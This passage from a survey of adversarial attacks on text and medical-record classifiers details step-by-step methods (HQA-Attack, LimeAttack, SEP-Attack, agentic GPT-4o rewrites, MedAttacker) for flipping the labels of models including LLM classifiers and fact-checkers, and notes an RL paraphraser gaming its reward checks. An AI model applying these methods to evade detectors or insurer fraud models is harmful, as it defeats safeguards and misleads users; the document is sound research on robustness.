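This comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, which took the generator from weaker than DeepWordBug to stronger than it. In a check of 100 successful texts, 94.6% of workers' labels matched the original labels. The workers rated the texts' similarity to the originals at 1.92 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the changes were often noticeable even though the sentiment stayed the same.

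In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to T5, a pretrained language model that they used to paraphrase sentences. A paraphrase earned no reward if it failed automatic checks on meaning, contradiction, grammar and length. The training also penalized the model for drifting too far from how it originally wrote.

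For each test sentence, the model wrote 48 paraphrases, and the attack succeeded if any of them passed the checks and fooled the classifier. On short film reviews, the best of three training runs succeeded on 85.5% of sentences with 48 queries each, but results varied widely between runs. A version of TextFooler under the same checks succeeded on 67.7% with an average of 52 queries, and the strongest search reached 93.9% but needed 976.

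The model also learned to exploit weaknesses in the checks by inserting telephone numbers, repeating phrases, cutting sentences short and adding words such as "nonetheless" to soften a review. Roth and colleagues added rules against some of these tricks. In a small human check on financial news, only 59% of the model's successful texts still had the original label, compared with 50% for the strongest search attack. Before this training, the paraphraser had kept the label every time but had succeeded only about an eighth as often.

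### When the training pays off

The 48 queries exclude training. In every pass through the training data, the paraphraser generated one version of each text to learn from and 48 more to update the baseline, and the victim model had to score each version that passed the checks. Suppose that training takes 100,000 queries, which would cost $200 at the price Zang and colleagues paid. If the attacker would otherwise use a search that takes 976 queries per text, the queries saved would make up for training after about 108 texts. If the search takes only 52, that would take 25,000 texts, though the trained model would also succeed more often.

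Training may also add little if the untrained attacker is already strong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, adjusted a small part of BERT so that it would propose more damaging replacements for a given victim model. The attack still ranks words and punctuation by deletion, then tries up to 40 replacements at each of the three highest-ranked positions. Against BERT classifiers that judge sentence pairs, the results with and without training were:

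| Dataset | Accuracy after attack, untrained | Accuracy after attack, trained | Queries, untrained | Queries, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7% | 2.0% | 18 | 13 |
| MNLI, matched | 3.0% | 0.9% | 14 | 15 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 2.1% | 0.8% | 32 | 16 |

The matched MNLI set contains the same kinds of writing as the training data, and the mismatched set contains other kinds. The untrained attacker had already flipped nearly all the correct answers, and training removed more than half of those that remained. The query counts again exclude training. The attack had no grammar check, and the reward in these tests ignored similarity. One successful attack changed "people." to "peopleg".

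XARELLO, which Przybyła, McGill and Saggion introduced in 2024, uses reinforcement learning to attack misinformation detectors and relies on the detectors' probabilities. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), the same researchers acknowledge that this approach assumes the attacker will target the same model many times. If the provider updates the model often, the training may be out of date before the attacker has used it enough to justify the effort. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), another attack on misinformation detectors, avoids reinforcement learning. Its developers argue that reinforcement learning needs frequent, informative rewards, and that each attempt requires querying a service that may charge for queries and limit their number.

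## 2021 to 2026: Attacks that see only labels, attacks by transfer, and language models as classifiers

If a service returns only a label, the attacker can see whether removing a word changes the label, but not how close the label came to changing. Removing a single word rarely changes it, so nearly every word gets a saliency score of 0. Zang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a stand-in model that returned scores.

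Most label-only attacks instead replace many words at random until the label flips, then restore the original words one by one as long as the label stays flipped. Near the point where the label changes, a single word is often enough to change it back, so labels become informative again. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, used a genetic algorithm to make the altered texts more similar to the originals. Later attacks tried to use fewer queries.

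### Restoring words in HQA-Attack

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, draw up to 50 substitutes per word from counter-fitted vectors. Their attack runs as follows:

1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random substitutes until the label flips. Give up if it never does.
2. For each changed word, calculate how similar the text would be to the original with that word restored. Try the restorations from the most similar result down, and keep the first that leaves the label flipped. Recalculate and repeat until no more words can be restored.
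3. Go through the remaining changed words in a random order that favours those with substitutes close to the original. For each, try five random substitutes and keep the one that gives the highest similarity without losing the flip.
4. Look for a better substitute near that one, in the direction u defined below.
5. Go back to the original text and insert the new substitutes one at a time until the label flips. Return to step 2, and stop when the queries run out.

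The Universal Sentence Encoder measures similarity, so only the label checks use queries. To find u, the attack samples five synonyms of the current substitute and calculates the similarity sⱼ that each would give:

u = Σⱼ αⱼ(vⱼ − v), where αⱼ = (sⱼ − s) / Σₗ |sₗ − s|

Here v and s are the current substitute's vector and similarity, and vⱼ is the vector of the j-th synonym. Suppose the current similarity is 0.80 and there are two synonyms, and that substituting the first would give 0.84 and the second 0.78. Their weights are then 0.67 and −0.33, so u points towards the first synonym and away from the second.

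In the toy review "great film, funny script, dull ending", a random start might use "grand" (+1.0) for "great", "comical" (−0.4) for "funny", and the neutral words "movie" and "screenplay" for "film" and "script". The sum is −0.2, so the label is negative. Restoring "film" and "script" doesn't change the label, but restoring either "great" or "funny" makes it positive again, so the attack keeps "grand" and "comical". Finding these two influential words takes five queries, including one for the altered text. With 20 changed words, the restoring step could take up to 210 queries.

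Only step 1 determines whether the attack succeeds. HQA-Attack and three earlier attacks with the same random start therefore all left BERT with 1.0% accuracy on short film reviews and 0.1% on IMDB. The attacks differ in how close their finished texts are to the originals. The table shows the share of words changed and the similarity to the original after at most 1,000 queries. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate a direction for their changes in the space of word vectors.

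| Attack on BERT | Short film reviews | AG's News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 14.5%, 62.5% | 17.8%, 60.5% | 5.6%, 83.2% |
| TextHoaxer | 11.9%, 67.3% | 15.8%, 63.2% | 5.2%, 84.7% |
| LeapAttack | 14.6%, 61.6% | 16.1%, 62.6% | 5.0%, 84.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 11.1%, 74.2% | 11.0%, 73.8% | 3.6%, 89.2% |

On long texts, most of the improvement comes from restoring original words. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, the random start changed 31.0% of the words, while the full attack changed 3.3%. When Liu and colleagues chose substitutes at random instead of searching for better ones, the share of changed words rose only to 3.9%.

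In one short review, the attack flipped BERT's label from negative to positive by replacing "enamored" with "enthralled". Ten volunteers gave the correct label to 87.4% of the altered short reviews and 88.6% of altered IMDB reviews, a few points more than for the other attacks. The volunteers' accuracy on the original reviews is missing, so it's unclear how many of their errors the changes caused.

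### Estimating importance from labels

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, start from the original text and estimate which words matter before changing any. They use LIME, a method that explains a model's decision on one input by fitting a simpler model around it:

1. Make as many copies of the text as it has words, mask a random selection of words in each, and query the victim model with every copy.
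2. Fit a linear model to the labels, g = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is masked. The coefficient θᵢ is the word's estimated importance.
3. Replace words from the most important down, keeping ten altered texts at a time, until one flips the label.

In the toy review, the label becomes negative only when both "great" and "funny" are masked. If each copy masks every word with probability 1/2, a fit to a very large number of copies would give those two words coefficients of 0.5 and all others 0. This identifies the right pair but doesn't show that "great" has the larger weight. With only six copies, there is an 18% chance that all of them stay positive, in which case the fit gives no information about which words matter.

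Labels also don't show which failed text came closest to changing the classifier's decision. LimeAttack therefore keeps a mix of texts, a third of them the most similar to the original, a third the least similar, and a third chosen at random. On short film reviews, this flipped 39.3% of BERT's labels, compared with 35.8% when the attack kept only the most similar texts.

With 100 queries and at most 10% of words changed, LimeAttack beat four other label-only attacks on BERT in all four text collections, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. In a separate test without a query limit, LimeAttack needed far more queries than TextFooler, which uses scores, to reach a similar success rate. On short film reviews, LimeAttack flipped 47.6% of BERT's labels with an average of 821 queries, while TextFooler flipped 46.5% with 51.

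Two later attacks address the weaknesses of these searches. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of words that are enough to preserve a label. It keeps a group visible, masks other words at random and estimates how often the label stays the same. In one film review, "great" and "character" together were enough to preserve the label, but "great" alone was not. However, changing such a group may not flip the label. In the toy review, keeping "great" visible always preserves the positive label, yet masking only "great" doesn't change it. The attack can still succeed because it moves on to other words when its first group fails.

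Once a greedy search restores a word, it never reconsiders that choice. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the search return to any changed position. It begins with a randomly altered text and repeatedly proposes a new substitute at one of the changed positions. It accepts or rejects each proposal at random, favouring texts that are fluent and similar to the original, and positions where earlier changes flipped the label. It queries the classifier only for proposals it accepts.

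### A chain of three attacks

Because these searches work differently, they succeed on different texts. *OASIS*, from August 2026, uses this by running three attacks in order, with 1,000 queries in total. If one fails, the next starts again from the original text with the remaining queries. *OASIS* accepts a text only if the label flips, at most 10% of the words have changed and similarity is at least 0.9.

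The researchers looked for a chain of attacks that combined a high success rate with few changed words. They chose it once, using BERT and 100 short film reviews, and reused it everywhere else. The chain was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard uses a local model to find vulnerable words, and TextHacker learns word importance from its own earlier edits.

Seven attacks can form only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered chains of three. The genetic search could run up to 330 evaluations, so trying every chain might have taken no more computation.

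The table shows the chain's success rate, with the best single attack's rate in brackets. One version of the language model Qwen2.5 classified texts from instructions alone (zero-shot), while the other had further training on the task (fine-tuned).

| Victim model | SST-2 | AG's News | Yahoo! Answers | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level CNN | 52.3% (36.5%) | 60.3% (59.1%) | 79.8% (76.1%) | 85.2% (81.4%) |
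| Word-level LSTM | 38.7% (29.6%) | 42.5% (42.2%) | 66.1% (62.2%) | 89.3% (81.4%) |
| DistilBERT | 44.8% (43.8%) | 36.8% (32.5%) | 61.2% (55.6%) | 75.1% (73.9%) |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 48.7% (47.2%) | 60.4% (53.6%) | 51.5% (49.4%) | 40.1% (38.3%) |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42.0% (37.5%) | 41.2% (40.4%) | 56.5% (55.8%) | 64.2% (61.3%) |

The chain came first in all 20 tests, but in eight of them it led by less than two points, and such small leads may not be reliable. On Yahoo! Answers, a different chain that also began with HQA-Attack flipped 49.5% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5's labels, while HQA-Attack alone flipped 55.8%. If HQA-Attack had received the full budget in that chain, adding two more attacks could not have lowered the rate, apart from random variation.

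The best single attack also depended on whether Qwen2.5 was used zero-shot or fine-tuned. LimeAttack flipped 38% to 54% of the zero-shot version's labels, compared with 16% to 19% for HQA-Attack. On the fine-tuned version, HQA-Attack flipped 38% to 61% and LimeAttack 16% to 23%. This is a good argument for combining the two attacks.

The limits did not guarantee natural text. One successful review opens "coldly are now two signs", where the original presumably began with "there".

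### Transfer from a weighted group of models

Transfer attacks get their scores from surrogate models. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu and colleagues use four surrogates at once. An attack on BERT, for example, uses ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. It runs as follows:

1. Generate many random sets of weights for the surrogates and select four that differ strongly from one another.
2. For each set, measure the group's confidence in the true class y:

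   δ = Σₙ wₙ [Pₙ(y) − the highest probability Pₙ gives any other class]

3. Rank the words by deletion and insert the substitutes that lower δ most, until the text is slightly over the limit on changes. Then restore the least useful words until it is back within the limit. Do this ten times for each set of weights.
4. Make small further changes to each candidate and average δ over the results. Prefer candidates for which this average is low, since they don't depend on one exact wording.
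5. Send the ten best candidates to the victim model. The attack succeeds if any of them flips the label.

The weights can change which candidate looks promising. Suppose one surrogate favours the true class by 0.2 and another favours a wrong class by 0.4. With equal weights of 0.5, δ is −0.1 and the text appears to fool the group, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, δ is +0.08 and the text no longer appears to fool it.

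With ten queries, SEP-Attack flipped 58.8% of BERT's labels on AG's News and 99.1% on IMDB. The best attack that searched by querying BERT directly flipped 40.5% and 45.4% with 100 queries. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack's success rate was 75.3% against Google's service and 64.1% against Alibaba's, compared with 37.1% and 59.8% for the best competing attack with 100 queries.

These rates allow ten attempts per text, so they can't be compared with TextBugger's transfer rates, which allowed one. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 13% on each would be enough to reach 75.3% overall, although candidates made from the same review are not independent. Two older transfer attacks, also given ten attempts, succeeded on fewer than 20% of the reviews against either service, so SEP-Attack's candidates were clearly better.

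The more elaborate steps contributed little. Replacing the selected weights with random ones lowered the success rate against BERT on AG's News from 58.8% to 57.3%, and removing step 4 lowered it to 58.4%. The Yelp figure is 93.0% in the main results but 99.1% in the comparison of components. The second number matches the IMDB figure and is probably a copying mistake.

### Language models as classifiers

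To classify text with a language model, the user sends an instruction with the text, and a program maps the model's answer to a class, as *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to answer "positive" or "negative" in one word and attacked 100 film reviews with LimeAttack. The attack succeeded on 61% of the reviews against GPT-3 and 25% against ChatGPT.

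SEP-Attack's texts also transferred to language models, although all its surrogates were much smaller:

| Victim model | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

All three models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so these rates don't show how well the attack would work now.

Like BERT, these language models split unfamiliar words into subword tokens instead of replacing them all with the same "unknown" token. The misspellings "graet" and "gteat" may therefore have different effects, so the attacker has to test each one. The subword tokens also preserve most of the letters, so a model that saw many typing errors in training may still recognize the word.

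In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) compared misspellings with word replacements on 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Answering each question is a classification task with four options, and the attacks had access to the probability of each option.

| Model | Accuracy before | After BAE (words) | After DeepWordBug (characters) |
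|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 52% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 53% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 47% | 47% |

Misspellings did less damage than word replacements on two of the three models, but still lowered scores by 8 to 15 points. In a second test of Qwen2-7B, apparently with the same settings, BAE lowered the score by only 5 points and DeepWordBug did not lower it, so the figures for this model are uncertain. BAE may also have changed the meaning of some questions. In the survey of 378 readers, reviews altered by BAE were among those most often mislabelled.

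Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest that tokenization probably absorbs small spelling changes, but they did not test this. Tokenization only splits the misspelled word into pieces, so if the model recovers the intended word, it must do so in later processing.

### Rewrites by language-model agents

Language models can also carry out the attack. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) targeted systems that search for evidence and then label a political claim true or false. One GPT-4o agent rewrites the whole claim. If the label doesn't flip or the rewrite fails automatic checks on meaning and coherence, a second agent revises the first one's instructions. The agents get ten attempts per claim and see only the label.

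The table shows success rates on a sample of 500 claims. The last column shows the rates when, as a defence, GPT-4o simplified each rewrite before the system classified it.

| System | Best word or character attack | Agents' rewrites | Rewrites after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL (Qwen2-VL-72B with Google search) | 3.9% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact (GPT-4o-mini with Google search) | 2.2% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
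| Perplexity Sonar | 1.2% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ClaimBuster (older keyword search) | 26.6% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

ClaimBuster's result is less dramatic than it looks. An answer of "not enough information" counted as an error, so a rewrite could succeed just by avoiding the keywords the system needed to find a match.

The comparison with older attacks was also uneven. DeepWordBug, TextBugger, TextFooler and CLARE need probabilities, so they worked on a RoBERTa surrogate while the agents queried the real systems. Ten queries may not have been enough for TextFooler to rank the words of a typical claim. Bethany and colleagues argue that rewriting explains most of the gap, because the first agent alone succeeded on 14.6% to 35.9% of claims against the three modern systems. But that agent also had direct access to those systems, so the test doesn't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of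 access. A fairer comparison would include label-only word attacks such as LimeAttack.

Some rewrites may have changed the claim. Successful ones often added words such as "might" and "reportedly", and a statement that something reportedly happened can be true even if it didn't happen. GPT-4o checked that the rewrites kept the main assertion, but no person reviewed the successful ones.

The rewrites were also 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read, which is why simplifying them helped as a defence. The researchers appear to have tested this defence on rewrites made against the undefended systems, so it may work less well against agents that can adapt to it.

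## 2018 to 2020: The first attacks on models of medical records

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes, which are discrete symbols like words, so neural networks that read them can be attacked in much the same way as text classifiers. The first three attacks on models of electronic health records (EHRs) were white-box attacks that used the victim model's gradients. The earliest changed measurements such as heart rate, and the other two changed codes.

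### What a risk model reads

A risk model uses a patient's medical record to predict what will happen to them. *Analysis of heart failure patient trajectories using sequence modeling* (2025), for example, tested six models on 42,820 Swedish patients with heart failure. The models used diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures to predict readmission or death within a year.

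Measurements usually go into a model as a table of numbers, with a row for each measurement and a column for each hour. Diagnoses go in as a series of visits, each with a set of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A patient might get the codes 278.00 (obesity) and 401.1 (benign essential hypertension) in March, 401.1 alone in April, and 272.0 (high cholesterol) two years later.

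Like words, medical codes come from a fixed vocabulary, and a model can give each one its own vector. An attacker can also remove a code and measure how much the prediction changes. But while a reader can still recognize "graet" as "great", changing a digit of 401.1 produces either a different diagnosis or an invalid code.

Medical records also differ from text in how they represent time. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *MedAttacker* that the codes within a visit have no order and that visits are sporadic. Swapping two codes in the same visit therefore changes nothing, but moving a code to another visit may change a lot.

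Adversarial examples are also harder to define for medical records. Editing a record does not change whether the patient later dies, so the correct label stays the same. But a code states a fact about the patient, and a good model should predict a higher risk if the record lists heart failure. A changed prediction may therefore be a reasonable response to false information.

### Changing measurements

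Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an LSTM that predicted whether patients would die in hospital. They used MIMIC-III, a database of more than 45,000 critical-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Each record contained six vital signs and 13 laboratory values for each of 48 hours, a total of 912 numbers. Sun and colleagues rescaled every measurement to between 0 and 1.

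For an original record X, the attack looks for an altered record X′ that minimizes:

max{Z_y(X′) − Z_t(X′), −κ} + λ‖X′ − X‖₁

Z_y and Z_t are the model's raw outputs for its original prediction and for the opposite one. The first term falls as Z_y drops relative to Z_t, and κ, usually 0, sets how far Z_t has to exceed Z_y. The second term adds up the sizes of all the changes, and λ sets its weight. A higher λ leads to changes in fewer entries.

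Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because altering many entries at once could give the record signs of diseases the patient never had. The attack runs as follows:

1. Use the gradient to shift the entries in the direction that weakens the original prediction.
2. Cancel every change smaller than λ.
3. Repeat until the prediction flips or the attack reaches its limit on steps.
4. Do this for several values of λ and keep the altered record with the lowest score D = √(m² + 2p²), where m is the largest single change and p is the share of entries changed.

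The factor of 2 is meant to favour changing few entries, but it has little effect when p is small. Changing 3% of the entries by at most 0.15 gives a score of 0.156. Changing 6% by at most 0.12 gives 0.147, which is better because the attack minimises the score, even though twice as many entries change and the largest change is only slightly smaller.

The LSTM had an AUC of 0.91, but only 41% of the patients it predicted would die actually died. Among patients the model had classified correctly, the attack could flip more than half of the predictions of survival by changing 3% of the entries, about 27 numbers, by less than 0.15 each. If heart rates in the data ran from 40 to 140 beats per minute, a change of 0.15 would be 15 beats per minute. Making the model predict survival for patients who died was harder, although that error could be more dangerous.

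### Finding the entries that matter

Sun and colleagues did not set out to help attackers. They wanted to find the entries where a mistake could change a prediction, so that doctors and nurses could check them. They gave each measurement at each hour a susceptibility score:

susceptibility = largest change in any patient × share of patients in whom the attack changed it

Adding up the scores over all 48 hours gave a ranking of the measurements, which depended on the direction of the attack.

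| Rank | From survival to death | From death to survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium (0.64) | Creatinine (1.95) |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide in arterial blood (0.61) | Sodium (1.48) |
| 3 | Bicarbonate (0.57) | Lactate (0.72) |
| 4 | Glucose (0.51) | Bicarbonate (0.56) |
| 5 | Creatinine (0.46) | pH (0.54) |

Lactate ranked third in one direction and sixteenth in the other. The attack mostly changed recent values, though for some measurements, including sodium and respiratory rate, values from earlier hours were more susceptible. Sun and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use susceptibility scores to decide how often to repeat expensive laboratory tests.

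The score is a questionable guide to harmful errors. It rises with the size of the change needed to flip a prediction, so an entry where a tiny error is enough can score lower than one that needs a large error. It also uses the largest change in any patient, so a single unusual case can raise it. The researchers filled in missing values with averages. Hospitals seldom run laboratory tests every hour, so many of the susceptible entries were probably never measured.

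An attack also finds the most damaging combination of changes, whereas a faulty instrument or a tired nurse is very unlikely to alter the right 27 numbers in the right directions. The experiment shows that the model has weak points, but not how often real errors would hit them. *Susceptible temporal patterns discovery* (2021) pursued the same aim on MIMIC-III by looking for vulnerable patterns over time.

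### LAVA and the choice of codes and visits

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAVA, an attack for records that span many visits. Such records have thousands of possible codes, nearly all of them absent from any one visit. LAVA selects both a code and the visit in which to change it.

LAVA combines a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each input affects the prediction, with attention, a mechanism that gives different parts of a record different weights in the prediction. The saliency map differs from DeepWordBug's saliency score, which needs only queries. LAVA uses the map and attention to make few changes and to avoid changes that someone would be likely to notice.

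LAVA lowered the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of attention-based models from 0.5 to 0.08. AUPR measures how well a model picks out the patients who have a condition without raising false alarms. Random guessing gives an AUPR about equal to the share of patients with the condition, so 0.08 would be no better than chance if 8% of patients had it. AUPR depends on how the model ranks patients, so it is not comparable with an attack success rate, which measures how many labels flip.

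*SurvAttack* (2024) classes LAVA as a white-box attack. MedAttacker, which has only black-box access, sometimes did better.

### When greedy search is guaranteed to work

*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang et al., 2020) examined what makes a classifier of discrete data easy to attack. Its records came from 7,314 patients and used 4,130 diagnosis codes. The attack could add any code to a visit or delete an existing one. A patient with 20 visits has 20 × 4,130 = 82,600 possible changes and about 3.4 billion pairs of changes, so trying every combination is impractical.

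Greedy search, which here retests every remaining change after each step, works well if changes help less when combined than they do separately, a property called submodularity. Let g(S) be the highest output for the attacker's target class that any selection of the changes in S can produce. The submodularity ratio γ is:

γ = min over S and A of Σ [g(S ∪ {a}) − g(S)] / [g(S ∪ A) − g(S)]

Here S is the set of changes already chosen, and A is a group of further changes. The numerator adds up the gain from making each change a in A separately, and the denominator is the gain from making them all together. Greedy search is then guaranteed to reach at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible output.

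Suppose that deleting either of two codes raises the target output by 0.1, but deleting both raises it by 0.4. The ratio of the separate gains to the joint gain is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If no other group has a lower ratio, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 39% of the best possible output. With a ratio of 1, the guarantee is 63%. If the best possible output is 0.9, these guarantees are 0.35 and 0.57, and only the second is enough to flip a label at a threshold of 0.5.

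If a model predicts high risk whenever either of two codes is present, deleting only one has no effect, but deleting both flips the prediction. The ratio is then 0, so there is no guarantee. PWWS can miss pairs of words for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues proved that a greedy search has better guarantees on smoother classifiers, which makes them easier to attack. An LSTM whose parameters are all positive is fully submodular, but this restriction can make it less accurate. Accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 93.0% on the medical records, but from 96.0% to 88.7% on a second dataset, of computer intrusions.

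### Matching pursuit and single-code attacks

Testing every possible change is slow, so Wang and colleagues shortened the search with a method based on orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Take each subset of the changes chosen so far, apply it to the record, and compute the gradient for all remaining changes.
2. Shortlist the few changes with the largest gradients.
3. Run the model on each shortlisted change and note the result.
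4. Add the change that helps most, and repeat until the prediction flips or the attack reaches its limit.

With a shortlist of two, the first round needs one gradient calculation and two tests instead of up to 82,600 tests. The number of subsets doubles with each chosen change, so later rounds take longer.

The table shows the average number of codes changed and the success rate on the medical records. The full greedy search was allowed an hour, while the other methods were allowed 60 seconds and used a shortlist of two. The third model is an LSTM with all parameters below −1 replaced by random positive values.

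| Search | Ordinary LSTM | Positive parameters | Some parameters replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy search | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% |
| Random shortlist | 3.65, 10% | 4.61, 45% | 4.43, 6% |
| Earlier gradient attack | 3.06, 98% | 1.96, 99% | 3.74, 97% |
| Matching pursuit | 2.06, 98% | 1.64, 99% | 2.97, 98% |

In the first row, adding or deleting one code in one visit flipped the prediction of heart disease for every record attacked. Even when the attack had to make the model at least 70% confident in the wrong answer, it needed at most 1.03 changes on average.

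This also makes the full search a poor test of the theory. It begins by trying every change to one code, so it will find a code that works by itself whatever the submodularity ratio. The earlier gradient attack and matching pursuit provide better evidence, because both needed fewer changes on the model with positive parameters, as the theory predicts, although the random shortlist needed more. Both gradient methods also missed many of the changes that would have worked alone. A gradient estimates the effect of a small change, but adding a diagnosis is a large one. Lengthening the matching-pursuit shortlist from two to ten lowered the average number of changes on the ordinary LSTM only from 2.06 to 1.82.

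Wang and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether an altered record still makes sense. Their attack could add any diagnosis, including one that would lead a doctor to expect heart disease. One wrong code is a more realistic clerical error than 27 coordinated changes to measurements, but the experiment shows only that each record had at least one such weak point, not how many.

### Who could alter a record, and why

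Money is the strongest motive for altering a record. In the United States, diagnosis codes help determine how much insurers pay, and Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that most of the data in an EHR exists to justify payments. Some providers upcode, billing for a more expensive diagnosis or service than the correct one, and insurers use automated fraud detectors to catch them.

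A diagnosis code that increases a hospital's payment can be accurate. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) explains that the US government's health insurance programmes pay more for a patient with diabetes who also has congestive heart failure. A hospital treating such a patient therefore has a legitimate reason to record both conditions.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, describe a less clear-cut case. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse payment for the combination. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension. Every code on the claim would be true, but the doctor would have left out another true code to get the claim approved. An attacker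 could automate the search for combinations of true codes that are likely to be approved.

A doctor who believes that a patient badly needs opioids might add certain codes or phrases to get past a model that blocks opioid prescriptions for patients it rates as high-risk. Finlayson and colleagues give a hypothetical example, based on TextBugger, in which changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence" lowers the risk rating from high to low. A drug company might alter measurements taken after treatment to make a trial look successful. An insurer might make mild cases look healthy so that it pays for fewer operations.

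These arguments were about incentives rather than actual attacks. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in healthcare, although cruder manipulation of billing was common. Their own experiments had covered only medical images.

One defence they propose is to store a digital fingerprint of the data when a hospital first records it, so that investigators can detect later changes. This would protect a scan or laboratory result better than a diagnosis code. The person who enters the code may want to mislead the model, in which case the fingerprint would match the misleading record.

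The three white-box attacks target models that predict illness or death, whereas a billing office trying to increase a payment would need to fool an insurer's payment or fraud model. The office would have no access to that model's gradients and might learn only whether the insurer had approved the claim.

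## 2021 to 2022: MedAttacker and the transfer of text attacks to diagnosis codes

When Gao and colleagues introduced DeepWordBug, they suggested that its techniques might also expose weaknesses in models of other discrete inputs, such as malware. Diagnosis codes are also discrete, and MedAttacker applies text-attack techniques to them. It combines a DeepWordBug score, PWWS's method of choosing substitutes and a reinforcement learning policy. Ye and colleagues released it as a preprint in December 2021 and published a shorter version a year later.

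Ye and colleagues describe MedAttacker as the first black-box attack on models that predict health risks. They argue that companies train these models on private data and offer them as cloud services, so an outsider can't read the parameters. MedAttacker is a score-based attack that still needs the model's risk score, so a billing office that learned only whether an insurer had approved a claim could not use it.

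### Visits as sentences and codes as words

To run text attacks on medical records, Ye and colleagues treat each visit as a sentence and each code as a word. Codes can't be misspelled, so every change in their experiments swaps one real code for another. MedAttacker chooses what to swap in two stages, first a visit and then a code within it:

1. Query the victim model with the first visit alone, then with the first two, and so on. The rise in the true class's probability when a visit is added is that visit's contribution.
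2. Remove each code in turn from the full record and query again. The fall in the true class's probability is the code's saliency score.
3. Normalize the contributions to get a probability of choosing each visit. Do the same with the saliency scores to get a probability of choosing each code within its visit.
4. Draw a visit at random from these probabilities, then a code within that visit.
5. Try up to ten other codes from the same diagnostic category in its place. Keep the one that lowers the true class's probability most.
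6. Stop if the prediction flips. Otherwise return to step 4, until the attack has made five changes.
7. If all five changes fail, update the probabilities with REINFORCE, using the fall from each swap as its reward. Then start a new attempt.

A toy risk model with invented weights illustrates the starting probabilities. It begins every sum at −1.0 and adds 0.8 for obesity, 0.6 for each record of hypertension and 0.5 for high cholesterol. A patient has records of obesity and hypertension in March, hypertension again in April, and high cholesterol two years later. The sum is 1.5, so the model gives a probability of 0.818 that the patient will develop the disease. This example assumes that the prediction is correct.

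| Visit | Code | Chance of drawing the visit | Chance of the code within it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Obesity | 0.601 | 0.584 | 0.351 |
| March | Hypertension | 0.601 | 0.416 | 0.250 |
| April | Hypertension | 0.241 | 1 | 0.241 |
| Two years later | High cholesterol | 0.158 | 1 | 0.158 |

Suppose the attack draws obesity, and the best substitute has a weight of −0.3. The probability falls to 0.599, which gives a reward of 0.219. If the attack then draws April's hypertension and finds a substitute with a weight of 0, the probability falls to 0.450 and the prediction flips.

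All the scores in this example are positive, so dividing each by the total gives valid probabilities. A code that lowers the true class's probability has a negative score, and Ye and colleagues don't specify how they normalize negative scores.

### Where the formulas come from

The table compares MedAttacker's formulas with the ones they resemble. In the formulas, p is the probability the victim model assigns to the true class, x is a text of m words, V is a record, v is a visit and c is a code.

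| Quantity | Text attack | MedAttacker |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | DeepWordBug's head score: p(x₁ … xᵢ) − p(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) | p(v₁ … vₜ) − p(v₁ … vₜ₋₁) |
| Saliency | Removal scoring: p(x) − p(x without xᵢ) | p(V) − p(V without cᵢ) |
| Best substitute | PWWS's gain: largest p(x) − p(x with w for xᵢ) | largest p(V) − p(V with c for cᵢ) |
| Starting policy | *Learning to Attack*: 1/m for every word | Normalized contributions and saliency scores |

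The visit contribution is the head score computed over whole visits instead of words. The saliency score suits medical records well because the codes within a visit have no order, so removing one doesn't disturb the positions of the others.

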